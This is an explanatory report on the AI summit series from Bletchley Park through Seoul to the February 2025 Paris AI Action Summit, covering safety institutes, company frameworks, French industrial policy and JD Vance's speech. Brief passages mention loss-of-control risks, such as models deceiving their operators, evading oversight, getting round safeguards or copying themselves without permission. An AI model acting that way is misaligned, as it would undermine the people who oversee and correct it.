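# The February 2025 Paris AI Action Summit and the turn away from AI safety in government language

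## AI safety as a government aim before Paris, 2023 to 2024

The AI Action Summit was an international meeting on artificial intelligence that France and India hosted in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. It was the third in a series. Britain held the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and South Korea and Britain held the second in Seoul in May 2024. Those two dealt mainly with the dangers of the most capable AI systems, while the main themes in Paris were investment and adoption. The US vice president, JD Vance, spoke dismissively there of "hand-wringing about safety", and the United States and the United Kingdom did not sign the final statement. By June 2025 both governments had also dropped the word "safety" from the names of the institutes they had founded to test AI models. Whether the Paris summit caused this change or only made visible a change already under way depends a good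 deal on what governments had committed to beforehand. Some of those commitments were quite specific, but almost none were binding.

### What the term covered

AI safety is the work of preventing serious harm from AI systems, including harm from systems that act against their makers' intentions. Governments took up the phrase in 2023 without agreeing on what it covered. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), an introductory note for the Bletchley meeting, said there was no universally agreed definition and proposed to treat AI safety as "the prevention and mitigation of harms from AI". The officials counted both intended and unintended harm, on any scale from one person to the whole world, whether it was physical, psychological or economic. Under this definition, a hospital algorithm that wrongly refuses treatment and a chatbot that helps someone build a biological weapon are both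 safety problems.

For the summit itself, the officials narrowed this sharply, mostly to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and to two kinds of risk, misuse and loss of control. Misuse means that a person uses AI to do harm, such as in a cyberattack or a biological attack. Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or shut down an AI system. Some researchers think loss of control is an "existential risk", meaning that it could end in human extinction or a permanent collapse of human prospects. The officials left misinformation, bias, discrimination and mass automation to domestic policy and to existing international processes.

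Britain took up this agenda late but quickly. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), a history of British AI regulation, describes a white paper of March 2023 in which ministers put growth first and called it premature to regulate the models behind products like ChatGPT. Around the same time, the government announced £100 million for a taskforce to build national capability and promote the broad adoption of "safe and reliable" models. An open letter that March called for a six-month pause in training the largest models, and a second, on 30 May, listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the second letter, and in May they also met the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, to argue that Britain could lead an international summit. In June, Sunak announced a summit and refocused the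 taskforce on safety under a new chair, the technology investor Ian Hogarth. The government kept its growth policy throughout. Shortly before the summit, Sunak complained that AI companies were "marking their own homework", but in the same speech he declined to rush into regulation.

### Bletchley Park, November 2023

About 150 people from governments, companies, universities and civil society took part, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). Twenty-eight countries, including the United States, India, Brazil, Nigeria and Saudi Arabia, sent representatives, as did the European Union. Hawks in Sunak's own party opposed inviting China, as Ritchie and colleagues recount, but his team thought an agreement without China would mean far less. A Chinese delegation attended and endorsed the closing text, which was the first commitment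 on global AI risk that all the leading AI nations had joined.

The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) opens with the benefits of AI, then covers fairness, privacy and bias, issues that the governments called "critically important", before turning to frontier AI. The governments named intentional misuse and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" as two sources of substantial risk. Alignment is the match between what an AI system pursues and what people want from it. They were especially concerned about risks in cybersecurity and biotechnology, and they recognised a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". The words "extinction" and "existential" do not appear. Even so, 28 governments had endorsed the idea that an AI system might do great damage without anyone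 intending it, which until then had been mainly a concern of researchers and philosophers.

The commitments that followed were modest. The governments resolved to build a shared scientific understanding of frontier risks and to develop "respective risk-based policies", which might differ from country to country. They said developers of unusually powerful systems had a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, but gave them no specific duty. They also agreed that countries should consider the merits of a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach to regulation, so the language of innovation appeared in the first document of the series.

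On the second day, a smaller group of governments and companies agreed on state-led testing of the next generation of models before release. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries and the EU alongside companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and xAI. China was not in this group. All the countries at the summit also backed a scientific review of frontier AI's capabilities and risks, and Britain commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, to chair it. The review was later named the International AI Safety Report.

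According to the UK government's record, participants suggested several stronger measures: putting voluntary commitments on a legal footing, requiring proof that a model is safe before deployment, and giving governments a role in testing models during training. They adopted none of these but agreed to discuss them again at the next summits, in South Korea and France.

### The complaint that the agenda was too narrow

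On 30 October 2023, before the delegates arrived, more than 100 organisations and experts sent Sunak an open letter criticising the summit. *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"* (Cantwell-Corn, 2023) summarises the letter for Connected by Data, one of the groups behind it. The signatories included Amnesty International, Mozilla and trade union confederations from Britain, Europe and the United States. They called the summit a closed-door event, "overly focused on speculation" about remote existential risks from systems built by the companies that were trying to shape the rules. They wanted it to address harms that were already happening: algorithms that fire workers, unfair profiling of loan applicants, biometric surveillance and discredited predictive policing.

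Two days later, the American vice president made a version of the same point at the US embassy in London. In *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, Harris (2023) accepted that AI-enabled cyberattacks and AI-designed bioweapons could endanger humanity's existence. She then asked whether it was not also existential for an old man when a faulty algorithm removed him from his healthcare plan, or for a young father's family when biased facial recognition put him in prison. She proposed that AI safety should cover "the full spectrum of AI risk". So on the day the first summit opened, the two governments that did most to make safety an official aim already disagreed in emphasis about what it was.

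The criticism applies more to the summit's programme than to the documents, since the declaration mentions present harms and the British institute's remit included them from the start. The critics were also asking for more protection. The letter's signatories wanted AI to be "truly safe", and Harris called for legislation. But because the summit concentrated on future catastrophe and included those likely to cause it, people who cared a great deal about AI harms could attack it, and a later host who wanted to widen the programme could cite their objections.

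### The safety institutes

The longest-lasting results of that week were two new public bodies called AI safety institutes, which test advanced AI models and study their risks. Britain created the first by converting its taskforce. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) set out the plan and the institute's mission, which was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from sudden advances in AI. Ministers argued that government should do this work mainly because the leading companies carried out most evaluations themselves, with no way for outsiders to verify the results, and because tests that touch on national security require secret knowledge that only governments hold.

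The institute planned to examine models in four areas:

- **Dual-use capabilities:** how far a model would help someone commit cybercrime, obtain weapons, or do dangerous work in biology or chemistry.
- **Societal impacts:** manipulation, bias, loss of privacy, effects on democracy.
- **System safety and security:** how easily a determined attacker can break a model's safeguards or steal the model itself.
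- **Loss of control:** whether a model can deceive its operators, copy itself without help, or adapt when people try to intervene.

The institute was not a regulator and had no power to compel anything. It relied on companies to grant access to their models, would not certify any system as "safe" and took no responsibility for decisions to release one. Its founding paper defined "AI security" as protecting AI systems from attack, theft and disruption. From 2025 governments used the phrase more broadly, for AI risks related to national security and crime.

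Britain's AI Safety Institute, which began as a taskforce, gained money and staff quickly by government standards. Ritchie and colleagues put its funding, initially £100 million, far above that of its American and EU equivalents. The institute wrote in its third progress report that, after almost eight months of work, including its time as a taskforce, it had 23 technical researchers and had begun testing advanced systems before their release. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, whose models the institute tested, said that it moved "as quickly as a tech startup".

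Harris announced the American counterpart in her London speech. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's press release *At the Direction of President Biden* (2023), the new institute would sit within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. It would develop standards for the safety, security and testing of AI models and for authenticating AI-generated content, and it would give researchers places to test models. It would also support the department's duties under an executive order that President Biden had signed that week, which a later president could revoke without Congress's approval.

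### Seoul, May 2024

The second summit had a broader programme and dropped "Safety" from its name, changing from the "AI Safety Summit" to the "AI Seoul Summit". Leaders of ten countries and the EU, the same group that had met behind closed doors on testing at Bletchley, declared that safety, innovation and inclusivity were "interrelated goals". The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) contains their declaration and a longer statement by ministers, which has a part on each goal. The ministers promised in the innovation part to support AI in manufacturing, logistics and finance and to ease small firms' access to resources. The inclusivity part covers developing countries, education and linguistic diversity. Safety still came first, and the detailed promises were about safety.

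The best known of these were the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, usually called the Seoul commitments, which sixteen companies agreed to. The companies included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, along with Mistral AI from France, Samsung from South Korea and Zhipu AI from China. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) is an archived copy of the full text. Each company was to publish a safety framework before the summit in France, explaining how it would handle severe risks. In outline, a company assesses the risks of a model before deployment and, where appropriate, before and during training. It sets thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be "intolerable" unless adequately reduced, and explains how it chose them, with examples. It then states what safeguards will keep the model below the thresholds and what it will do if they fail.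 If no safeguard is enough, the company must "not develop or deploy a model or system at all".

Taken literally, that last promise is strong, since it covers development as well as release. But each company sets its own thresholds. Governments may have a say in them "as appropriate", and companies may change their approach if they explain why and may withhold commercially sensitive details. In the UK government's press release *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), Beth Barnes of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, welcomed the prospect of "red lines", while Bengio added that regulation would have to accompany a voluntary promise. Aidan Gomez, who runs the signatory company Cohere, instead praised a growing focus on disinformation, data security and bias. Evidently some of the companies that signed did not share the view of risk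 behind the commitments.

Ministers from 27 countries and the EU also promised to identify the thresholds at which a frontier model's risks would be severe without safeguards. They were more precise than the Bletchley text about what might cross those thresholds. Their examples included a model that gives real help to non-state actors seeking chemical or biological weapons, and a model that evades human oversight by deceiving people, getting round its safeguards or copying itself without permission. China took part in the discussions in person but is not among the signatories listed in the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* (2024), so the more precise text no longer had the backing of every major AI power. Brazil and Ireland, both present at Bletchley, are also missing from the list.

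The leaders also agreed to link their institutes. The network first met in San Francisco in November 2024, with the United States as chair and nine other members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the UK. Its early work was more cautious than the rhetoric about catastrophe. According to NIST's fact sheet on the launch of the network (2024), governments and foundations committed over $11 million to research on the risks of AI-generated content, such as fraud and sexual imagery. The first joint test examined one model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, on academic knowledge, made-up answers and performance across languages. The testers wanted to learn how to test together, and they found that small differences in method could change the results. At the time of the meeting, the US government also announced a taskforce under its safety institute to examine AI in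 relation to weapons, cyberattacks and critical infrastructure, so the institute already had a national security role before it was renamed.

### What was due in Paris

At the end of 2024, much unfinished work was due by the Paris summit. The 16 companies still had to deliver their frameworks. Ministers had stated "the ambition of developing proposals" on severe-risk thresholds before the summit, but had not promised to agree on them. Bengio's group had published an interim version of its report in time for Seoul and was due to finish the full one for governments to discuss. The institutes planned a larger round of joint testing. Governments had still not settled the question of binding rules, which they had postponed at Bletchley.

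Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025) argued in *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, a policy memo written shortly before the Paris meeting, that the summits' regular date had helped turn discussion into firm commitments, and gave the promised frameworks as one example. They were not detached observers, since Bengio contributed to the memo and former summit organisers advised them. Even so, they warned that political attention could wane, that the focus could drift, and that a programme confined to the safety of advanced AI could look "overly focused on potential negatives". France had already added tracks on the future of work and on innovation and culture. The memo proposed keeping the governance of advanced AI as a core track and discussing the opportunities in a second track with wider participation.

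Meanwhile, companies were still signing up to the Seoul commitments. The UK government added more names to its official page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit opened.

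## How France replaced safety with action, May 2024 to February 2025

On 21 May 2024, the French president, Emmanuel Macron, joined the opening day of the Seoul summit by video link from the Élysée Palace. That day he also told technology executives, politicians and EU commissioners at the palace that AI was "an existential battle" for France and Europe, because their ability to create wealth would depend on it. He promised €400 million for AI at nine universities and a new investment fund, with a quarter of the money coming from the state, according to *Macron announces new investments in tech* (Davies, 2024). Macron used "existential", which in the debates of 2023 had usually referred to the possible end of humanity, to describe the danger of falling behind in an industry. He did so while Joe Biden was still the American president, almost nine months before Vance's speech in Paris.

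### The French view of the risks

The thinking behind the French programme had already been published in March 2024, when a government-appointed commission of fifteen experts gave Macron a plan for national AI policy. Its co-chairs were the economist Philippe Aghion and Anne Bouverot, a former telecommunications executive with a doctorate in AI. Around the same time, Macron chose Bouverot as his special envoy to prepare the summit. Eight of the fifteen experts were technology executives, as Varoquaux (2024) noted in *AI impact, futures stakes, and governance*. One was Arthur Mensch, who runs Mistral AI, the Paris start-up widely seen as France's national champion.

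The French Artificial Intelligence Commission's *AI: Our Ambition for France* (2024) asked "Should we be afraid of AI?" and answered, "No, but as with any tool, we must be vigilant." The commission listed dangers including errors, discrimination, cybercrime, disinformation, disruption of the labour market and the concentration of power in a few companies. It called an existential threat "still hypothetical" and said it could not be "the alpha and omega of our approach to AI". It also saw no sign that generative AI made biological or chemical weapons any easier to produce than an online search did. But it did not dismiss extreme risks, and it wanted France to be able to evaluate the most advanced systems itself so that it could spot new dangers early.

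Their greatest fear was economic. They wrote that AI investment was twenty times larger in the United States than in France, and that a country that failed to catch up risked a "historic downgrade". They proposed public spending of €5 billion a year for five years.

The commission also suspected that talk of catastrophe served American interests. Pouget explained the reasoning in *France's AI Summit Is a Chance to Reshape Global Narratives on AI* (July 2024). If governments treat powerful models as dangerous, they will put conditions on who may build them, and the leading companies, most of them American, will meet those conditions most easily. The commission's example was a US rule that required cloud providers to report foreigners who trained powerful models on their machines. It saw this as a way to slow foreign competitors and make economic espionage easier. Pouget pointed out that Washington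 had imposed reporting duties on its own AI companies too, which weakens the charge. But the suspicion had already affected French policy. France had nearly stopped the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, from passing by trying to weaken its new restrictions on powerful systems, even though it had signed the Bletchley Declaration.

Pouget wrote that France had by then "deprioritized" misuse and loss of control, the two risks at the centre of the Bletchley summit. He thought openness and innovation might well appeal to countries that mainly worried about missing out on AI. But he warned that France would have to show that it was not simply protecting its own companies. He also said it needed a positive plan for dealing with risk, because rejecting the British and American framing would not be enough. Two days after his article appeared, Bouverot called for "concrete action" in an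 interview with Axios, *It's time for "concrete action," says Macron's AI expert* (2024). By then France had settled on the name AI Action Summit.

### Five tracks and a hundred countries

One of the five tracks in the renamed summit's programme covered safety. The *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit* lists the tracks as public interest AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance. Separate working groups prepared them. The groups began meeting in the summer of 2024 and grew to more than 700 participants from governments, companies, universities and campaign groups.

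Safety was part of the trust track, which Guillaume Poupard led. The organisers described safety and security as "central to trust" and presented the track as a continuation of the Bletchley and Seoul summits. They said Bletchley had started building a scientific consensus, and the next task was to develop shared technical tools and common standards. The track covered cybersecurity, disinformation, discrimination and serious harm from deliberate misuse of AI. It was also meant to "take stock" of companies' voluntary safety commitments. Its description did not mention loss of control. Shortly before the summit, Bouverot said there was no evidence of that risk at present.

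The Paris summit also drew far more countries than the 28 at Bletchley. In *France's AI Action Summit*, Laura Caroli, an analyst at the Washington think tank CSIS, counted more than 1,000 participants from over 100 countries. She observed that the larger number made agreement harder, but it suited a host who wanted attention and investment.

France had a serious argument for inviting so many countries. The organisers complained that only seven countries, including France, took part in all the main international initiatives on AI, while 119 took part in none. A government in Africa or South-East Asia would have to live with other countries' decisions on standards, access and acceptable risk without having had a say in them. India co-chaired the summit, sat on the steering committee and all five working groups, and helped lead the governance group. In *Bending AI development towards shared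 progress* (Bouverot, 2025), the envoy wrote that people in many countries wanted to be "real players" in AI development and not just its customers.

The French programme also addressed much of the campaigners' criticism of Bletchley, since its tracks covered workers, discrimination, the power of large companies, copyright, minority languages and energy use. Seen this way, France was widening the idea of harm to include what was already happening to people. But at the summit itself, discussion of current harms was also "notably muted", according to RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary from a British defence think tank.

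The most concrete result for poorer countries was a foundation called Current AI. It was to fund things that many people could use but few companies had reason to supply, such as open datasets, free software tools, and small models that need less computing power. The AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* names Chile, Finland, France, Germany, India, Kenya, Morocco, Nigeria and Slovenia as founding members of the platform underlying Current AI. The analyst Peter Wildeford criticised much of the summit in *Ten Takes on the Paris AI Action Summit* but welcomed this part. He put the initial funding at $400 million and thought it might grow to more than $2 billion. That is a large sum for public datasets and tools, but small compared with the private investments Macron announced the same week.

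The hosts treated energy as both a concern and a selling point. In the AI Action Summit press kit, the organisers warned that the industry's energy needs could be ten times higher in 2026 than in 2023, and called this path "untenable". A new Coalition for Sustainable AI, supported by 37 technology companies, was to develop common ways of measuring AI's environmental impact. In the same press kit, the organisers also advertised France as a good place to build data centres. About 93% of its electricity came from low-carbon sources in 2023, mostly nuclear power, and its net exports reached a record 89 terawatt-hours in 2024. The two positions are compatible, since a data centre in France causes fewer emissions than one that runs on coal or gas, but France was still responding to AI's growing demand for power partly by offering to supply it.

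### Investment, Mistral and the shock of DeepSeek

The organisers were open about the summit's commercial purpose. Four pages of the press kit praised France's start-ups, engineers, tax credits and power grid, and mentioned a bill to speed up planning permission for data centres. In November 2024, ministers launched 35 "AI Convergence" challenges as part of the summit. The French government's press release *AI Action Summit* (2024) said the challenges were meant to showcase the "dynamism" of French research and industry. A separate business day took place at Station F, a large start-up campus in Paris. Bouverot wrote that the summit gave France "a unique opportunity" to showcase its AI sector and announce new investments.

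Macron also announced the third phase of France's national AI strategy at the summit, as recorded by the Cour des comptes (2025), the national audit office. The first phase, from 2018, had mainly strengthened research, and the second had aimed to spread AI through the economy. So for the French state, the summit was part of a seven-year-old industrial policy as well as the third in a series of meetings about risk.

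Mistral was important to that policy because it offered a way to depend less on the United States. A Tech Policy Press article from just before the summit linked the broader agenda to France's wish for independence from larger powers. Mistral let others download and adapt many of its models, which fitted Macron's long-standing support for open technology. Mistral also gave the government a direct interest in how other countries regulated powerful models. The company and the French government had both lobbied for lighter rules in the AI Act.

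On 20 January 2025, three weeks before the summit, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through problems step by step before it answers. It performed about as well as OpenAI's best publicly available reasoning model, o1, on many tests, at a much lower price, and anyone could download it. Until then, many people had assumed that only a few American companies with enormous budgets could compete. R1 encouraged France because it suggested that a latecomer with open models might still catch up. It was also a warning, because a rival outside the West had caught up first. On 21 January, OpenAI and its partners added to the competitive pressure by announcing Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion on American data centres. In the weeks before the summit, governments began to back national champions of their own.

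Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the International AI Safety Report, warned in Paris on 6 February that a frantic race between companies could have "harmful" effects (Free Malaysia Today, *International report warns against loss of control over AI*, 2025). A company that fears losing to its competitors has less reason to delay a model for more testing.

France had changed the agenda before DeepSeek released R1. The working groups had existed since the previous summer, and the commission had written about an economic race in March 2024. R1 added urgency and made a summit about competition look well timed.

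### The safety report and the "science fiction" remark

Britain published the International AI Safety Report on 29 January 2025, less than two weeks before the summit. About 100 experts had worked on the 298-page review, and some 30 countries, including France, had supported it.

The experts wrote that future progress might be anything from slow to extremely rapid, and that methods for managing the risks were immature but could be improved. They described growing evidence that general-purpose AI could help people carry out cyberattacks or biological attacks. When Bengio presented the report at the École normale supérieure, a Paris university, he said that "proof is steadily appearing" of such risks, according to the Malaysian newspaper The Sun. This was a clear change from the French commission's assessment a year earlier, which saw no advantage over an online search.

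The experts broadly agreed that existing systems lacked the abilities to cause a loss of control, but they disagreed strongly about the next several years. Some thought it implausible, some thought it likely, and others thought it fairly unlikely but serious enough to deserve attention. Bouverot's claim that there was no evidence of the risk "today" was therefore defensible for existing systems, but it did not justify leaving the subject out of a summit about the technology's future.

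Her best-known remark went further, dismissing existential risks as "science fiction", according to Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit*, an article in an AI policy newsletter. The RUSI commentary traces this message to the opening address. The phrase was deliberate, and similar wording appeared elsewhere in the summit's material. In her introduction to the press kit, Bouverot had promised "a shift from science fiction to reality", though there she meant making AI less mysterious to the public. Banners in the main hall read "AI Science, not Science Fiction", according to a second RUSI commentary, *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*. Yet the summit gave little space to the main scientific review of AI risks. In the article she published that same week, Bouverot listed "a loss of control" first among the concerns that AI raised, so she was evidently willing to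 acknowledge the worry in writing. But she rejected it as a theme for the summit, telling reporters that the organisers did not want to spend their time "talking only about the risks", as The News International reported.

Speakers on the main stage followed her lead. *5 Notes from the Big Paris A.I. Summit* (2025), in the New York Times, noted that the organisers had invited speakers to talk up what AI could do for medicine and climate science. Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, said that "the biggest risk could be missing out", according to Axios in *"Don't miss out" replaces "doom is nigh" at Paris' AI summit* (2025). The report was discussed at a side event, which Transformer and RUSI both say took place in a back room. Both wanted the summit to do more about catastrophic risk, and Transformer's account in particular is angry, but Caroli and Wildeford also place the discussion outside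 the main programme.

People in Paris discussed safety at length. Caroli counted around 100 side events over about ten days, some of them on loss of control, and saw Bengio at many of them. *Paris AI Summit summary*, a set of slides by Knott, who attended, lists a science conference, meetings with the national safety institutes, and the first conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. On the second day, Renaissance Numérique, a French think tank, held a conference on testing AI, which it describes in *Towards a Global Cooperation around AI Safety* (2025). The European Commission says the EU's AI Office arranged a panel on how to govern trustworthy AI. Knott asked how any of this could get into the agreements that leaders signed. Officials at Bletchley had discussed frontier risks and then put them in a declaration, whereas in Paris researchers discussed those risks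 at separate events while leaders negotiated a text about other subjects.

### Who met the Seoul deadline

The Paris summit was also the deadline for the companies that had promised in Seoul to publish safety frameworks. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google already had them by then. Wildeford noted new ones from Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and xAI in the run-up to Paris, though xAI's was only a draft. He said that every leading company investing billions of dollars in AI now had a voluntary framework, but that many still lacked detail, especially on the thresholds and on how a company would know that a model had reached one.

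Mistral, the host country's most celebrated AI company, had signed in Seoul but published nothing. Wildeford was struck by how little anyone seemed to mind. A voluntary promise depends on someone checking whether companies have kept it and embarrassing those that have not. Governments could easily have done this in Paris by showing the names of all sixteen companies on a screen.

The organisers had said they would take stock of the commitments, but they left the companies' progress reports out of the main programme, according to the second RUSI commentary. The companies and other participants presented frameworks and new security threats in hotels around the city, at meetings that RUSI describes as "hastily organised". According to CSIS, many of the signatories had complied, but none presented its framework at the summit itself. They used the stage to talk about innovation and new products.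 Bouverot thought companies already had plenty of commitments and that governments should make these compatible with each other before asking for more. That is a reasonable position, but it does not explain why the existing commitments received so little attention.

The result was mixed, but large companies met the deadline set in Seoul in 2024 even though the host of the next summit had lost interest in it. The Seoul promises therefore had some effect without the host's support. No government used the occasion to ask whether the frameworks were any good.

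At the end of January 2025, however, the French government announced a public body to test AI models, INESIA, the national institute for AI evaluation and security. This carried out the commission's recommendation that France should be able to assess advanced systems itself. The word *sécurité* in the institute's name can mean either safety or security. INESIA coordinates existing agencies and research centres, and Wildeford pointed out that, unlike the British institute, it came without new resources. It was a modest step, but it shows that the government had not given up on technical work on risk, even though it gave the subject little prominence.

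### The money and the call for simpler rules

Macron closed the first day of the summit at the Grand Palais on 10 February with a speech aimed mainly at investors. The transcript, Macron (2025), *Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur l'intelligence artificielle*, does not contain "safety" or "risk" in English or French. He did promise to protect copyright, human creativity and children, and said that leaders would discuss "smart regulation" the next day. CSIS called these unusual choices for a description of the European approach, which had rested on fundamental rights, safety and trustworthiness since 2020.

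Macron's main announcement was €109 billion of private investment in France, mostly for data centres. He said this was on the right scale compared with "some big recent announcements" in the United States, evidently meaning Stargate. The two figures are similar per person, since the US has about five times as many people as France. But both are pledges, and Wildeford noted that it was unclear over how many years the French money would arrive or exactly how investors would spend it. Much of the money was foreign. The United Arab Emirates was expected to provide €30 to €50 billion for one large data-centre campus, and the Canadian investment firm Brookfield another €20 billion. Together they would provide roughly half the total, or more, although the plan was meant to make France more independent. Macron also urged European companies to buy European technology, and mentioned that Peugeot and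 Citroën had just finalised an agreement with Mistral.

He was most critical of European procedures. Europe had talent and electricity, he said, but "we are most of the time too slow". He wanted the EU to simplify its regulations and "synchronize with the rest of the world". For data centres and the approval of AI products, he promised the "Notre-Dame approach", named after the cathedral France had rebuilt in five years after the 2019 fire. The government would set a deadline, put one person in charge and streamline all the procedures. His advice to Europe was "Let's rush." He also turned President Trump's slogan about oil, "drill, baby, drill", into "plug, baby, plug", joking that France had no need to drill because nuclear power was already available.

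Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, spoke the next day, directly after Vance. Her tone was similar to Macron's and her message about speed was the same, but she used more of the language of safety than he had. She said that leadership in AI was still "up for grabs" and listed Europe's strengths in science, industrial technology and open-source software. She said that AI had to be safe and defended the AI Act as a single set of rules in place of 27 national ones, but she also promised to cut red tape.

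She also launched InvestAI, with a headline figure of €200 billion. More than 60 companies and investors had pledged €150 billion of this through a separate private initiative, and the Commission's plan added €50 billion. Of the total, €20 billion was to pay for four "gigafactories", very large computing centres for training AI models. Fortune (2025) nevertheless described the conversations on the sidelines as "sobering", because Europe was still so far behind in the AI race.

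On the day of her speech, the Commission also adopted its 2025 work programme, which proposed withdrawing the AI Liability Directive. This 2022 draft law would have made it easier for people harmed by AI systems to claim compensation in court. There is little evidence that the withdrawal was a product of the summit or a concession to Vance, who attacked European regulation that morning. Officials prepare the annual programme well in advance, and the Commission's stated reason was that member states and the European Parliament were unlikely to agree on the proposal. The withdrawal did fit the Commission's wider effort to reduce regulation, which Macron had been encouraging and which was under way before Vance arrived in Paris.

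## What JD Vance said on 11 February 2025

JD Vance had been vice president for three weeks when he spoke at the Grand Palais on the second morning of the summit. It was his first international trip in office, according to the Washington Examiner's *JD Vance praises AI as 'most promising' technology seen 'in generations'* (2025). The Associated Press report *JD Vance says AI is 'on par with the invention of the steam engine'* (Adamson and Madhani, 2025) called the speech his first major policy address as vice president. President Trump had already cancelled the main American policy on AI safety, so Vance was explaining that decision to other governments more than announcing a new one.

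### The orders of January 2025

President Biden had signed Executive Order 14110, on the "Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy" development of AI, two days before the Bletchley summit opened. Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, in an order that cancelled many of Biden's policies. AI Law Wiki's *Executive Order 14179* attributes the revocation to a separate order on AI that Trump signed three days later, but a letter to Congress in the White House's *House Document 119-28* (2025) confirms the earlier date.

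The Trump administration's *Executive Order 14179* (2025) set a new aim of working to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" for the sake of human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. It also called for AI systems free from "ideological bias or engineered social agendas". Trump's advisers had 180 days, until late July, to write an action plan. Officials also had to review everything federal agencies had done under Biden's earlier order and suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new aim.

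The order does not contain the word "risk" or mention the American AI Safety Institute, and the word "safe" appears only in the title of the order it replaced. When Vance arrived in Paris, the administration had a goal and a deadline but had not published a plan, and foreign governments had few other clues to what it wanted.

### The speech from beginning to end

Vance (2025), *Remarks*, is a 2,364-word transcript of a speech that lasted fifteen and a half minutes. Vance said he was there to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety, which had been the title of an earlier summit. He said that conferences on new technology were often "too risk averse", and that he had never seen an invention that so clearly called for the opposite attitude.

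He then made four points. First, American AI would remain the world's "gold standard", and the United States would be the partner of choice for other countries. Second, excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". Third, American AI would stay free of ideological bias and would not become a tool of censorship. Fourth, the administration would keep AI on a "pro-worker growth path". In introducing the second point, he said he was glad to notice a "deregulatory flavor" in many of the conversations at the summit. He had evidently heard the previous day's French message and treated it as support.

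Vance said the United States had every component of the AI industry, from chip design to applications, and that the most powerful systems would be built there with American chips. He stressed that the country wanted partners. He called for "international regulatory regimes" that encouraged AI rather than strangling it, and he asked Europeans to be more optimistic about the technology.

Vance became harsher when he turned to European law. He said he had heard that some governments were thinking of "tightening the screws" on American technology companies, and that America "cannot and will not accept that". He named two EU laws, the Digital Services Act and the GDPR. The Digital Services Act governs how online platforms deal with illegal and harmful content, and he said it policed "so-called misinformation". He accepted that governments should protect children from predators online, but said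 that stopping adults from reading an opinion was quite different. He said the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, burdened small firms with endless legal costs. He did not name the AI Act, and his specific complaints were about older rules on speech and privacy.

After a passage on energy and manufacturing, which contains the line about "hand-wringing", he criticised both large companies that asked for regulation and AI image generators that had depicted George Washington as black. He then accused "hostile foreign adversaries" of using AI for surveillance, censorship and propaganda. He warned governments that buying cheap, subsidised technology from such regimes, such as surveillance cameras and 5G equipment, meant "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master". He never said "China", but its vice premier, Zhang Guoqing, was attending the summit, and few listeners can have missed which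 country he meant. His reminder that people who do not pay for a product are themselves the product was probably also aimed at DeepSeek, which had released its free model three weeks earlier.

Vance promised that American workers would have "a seat at the table" in all major policy decisions, and finished with a story. The day before, his hosts had let him hold a sword that had belonged to the Marquis de Lafayette, the French officer who fought in the American Revolution. Vance said such weapons are dangerous in the wrong hands but "incredible tools for liberty and prosperity in the right hands". He said people might think of AI as dangerous too, but that if governments held themselves back from it, they would endanger the project that Lafayette and the American founders had begun.

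Vance conceded more in this comparison than in the rest of the speech, since a sabre is dangerous. But the harm a sabre does depends entirely on who holds it, so the comparison leaves out loss of control, where the worry is about what the system itself does. Vance then added that this did not mean "all concerns about safety go out the window", but that "focus matters".

### Five uses of the word "safety"

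Vance used the word "safety" five times. The times below are those at which each passage of the transcript begins.

| Time | Vance's words | What "safety" refers to |
|---|---|---|
| 0:21 | not there "to talk about AI safety" | The title of the Bletchley summit, and with it the official agenda of 2023 |
| 7:02 | "hand-wringing about safety" | An anxious attitude, in contrast to building things |
| 9:01 | an incumbent "asking us for safety regulations" | Rules that large companies request |
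| 9:01 | "whether that safety regulation is for the benefit of our people" | The same rules, and whose interests they serve |
| 14:56 | "all concerns about safety" | Worries about AI in general, which he accepted in principle |

Vance objected to safety as a conference title, an attitude and a reason for regulation, then conceded in a single sentence that some of the concerns might be valid. He never used the word "safety" for a particular danger, such as a cyberattack, an engineered disease or a system that resists correction. He also did not claim that AI was safe, or that the researchers who worried about it were wrong.

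The second use became the best-known line of the speech: "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety." Many people read it as a dismissal of the whole field. Kowatek's *In Paris, JD Vance skewers EU AI rules, lauds US tech supremacy* says Vance slammed AI safety "in all its guises", but also notes that he was contrasting safety with industrialisation.

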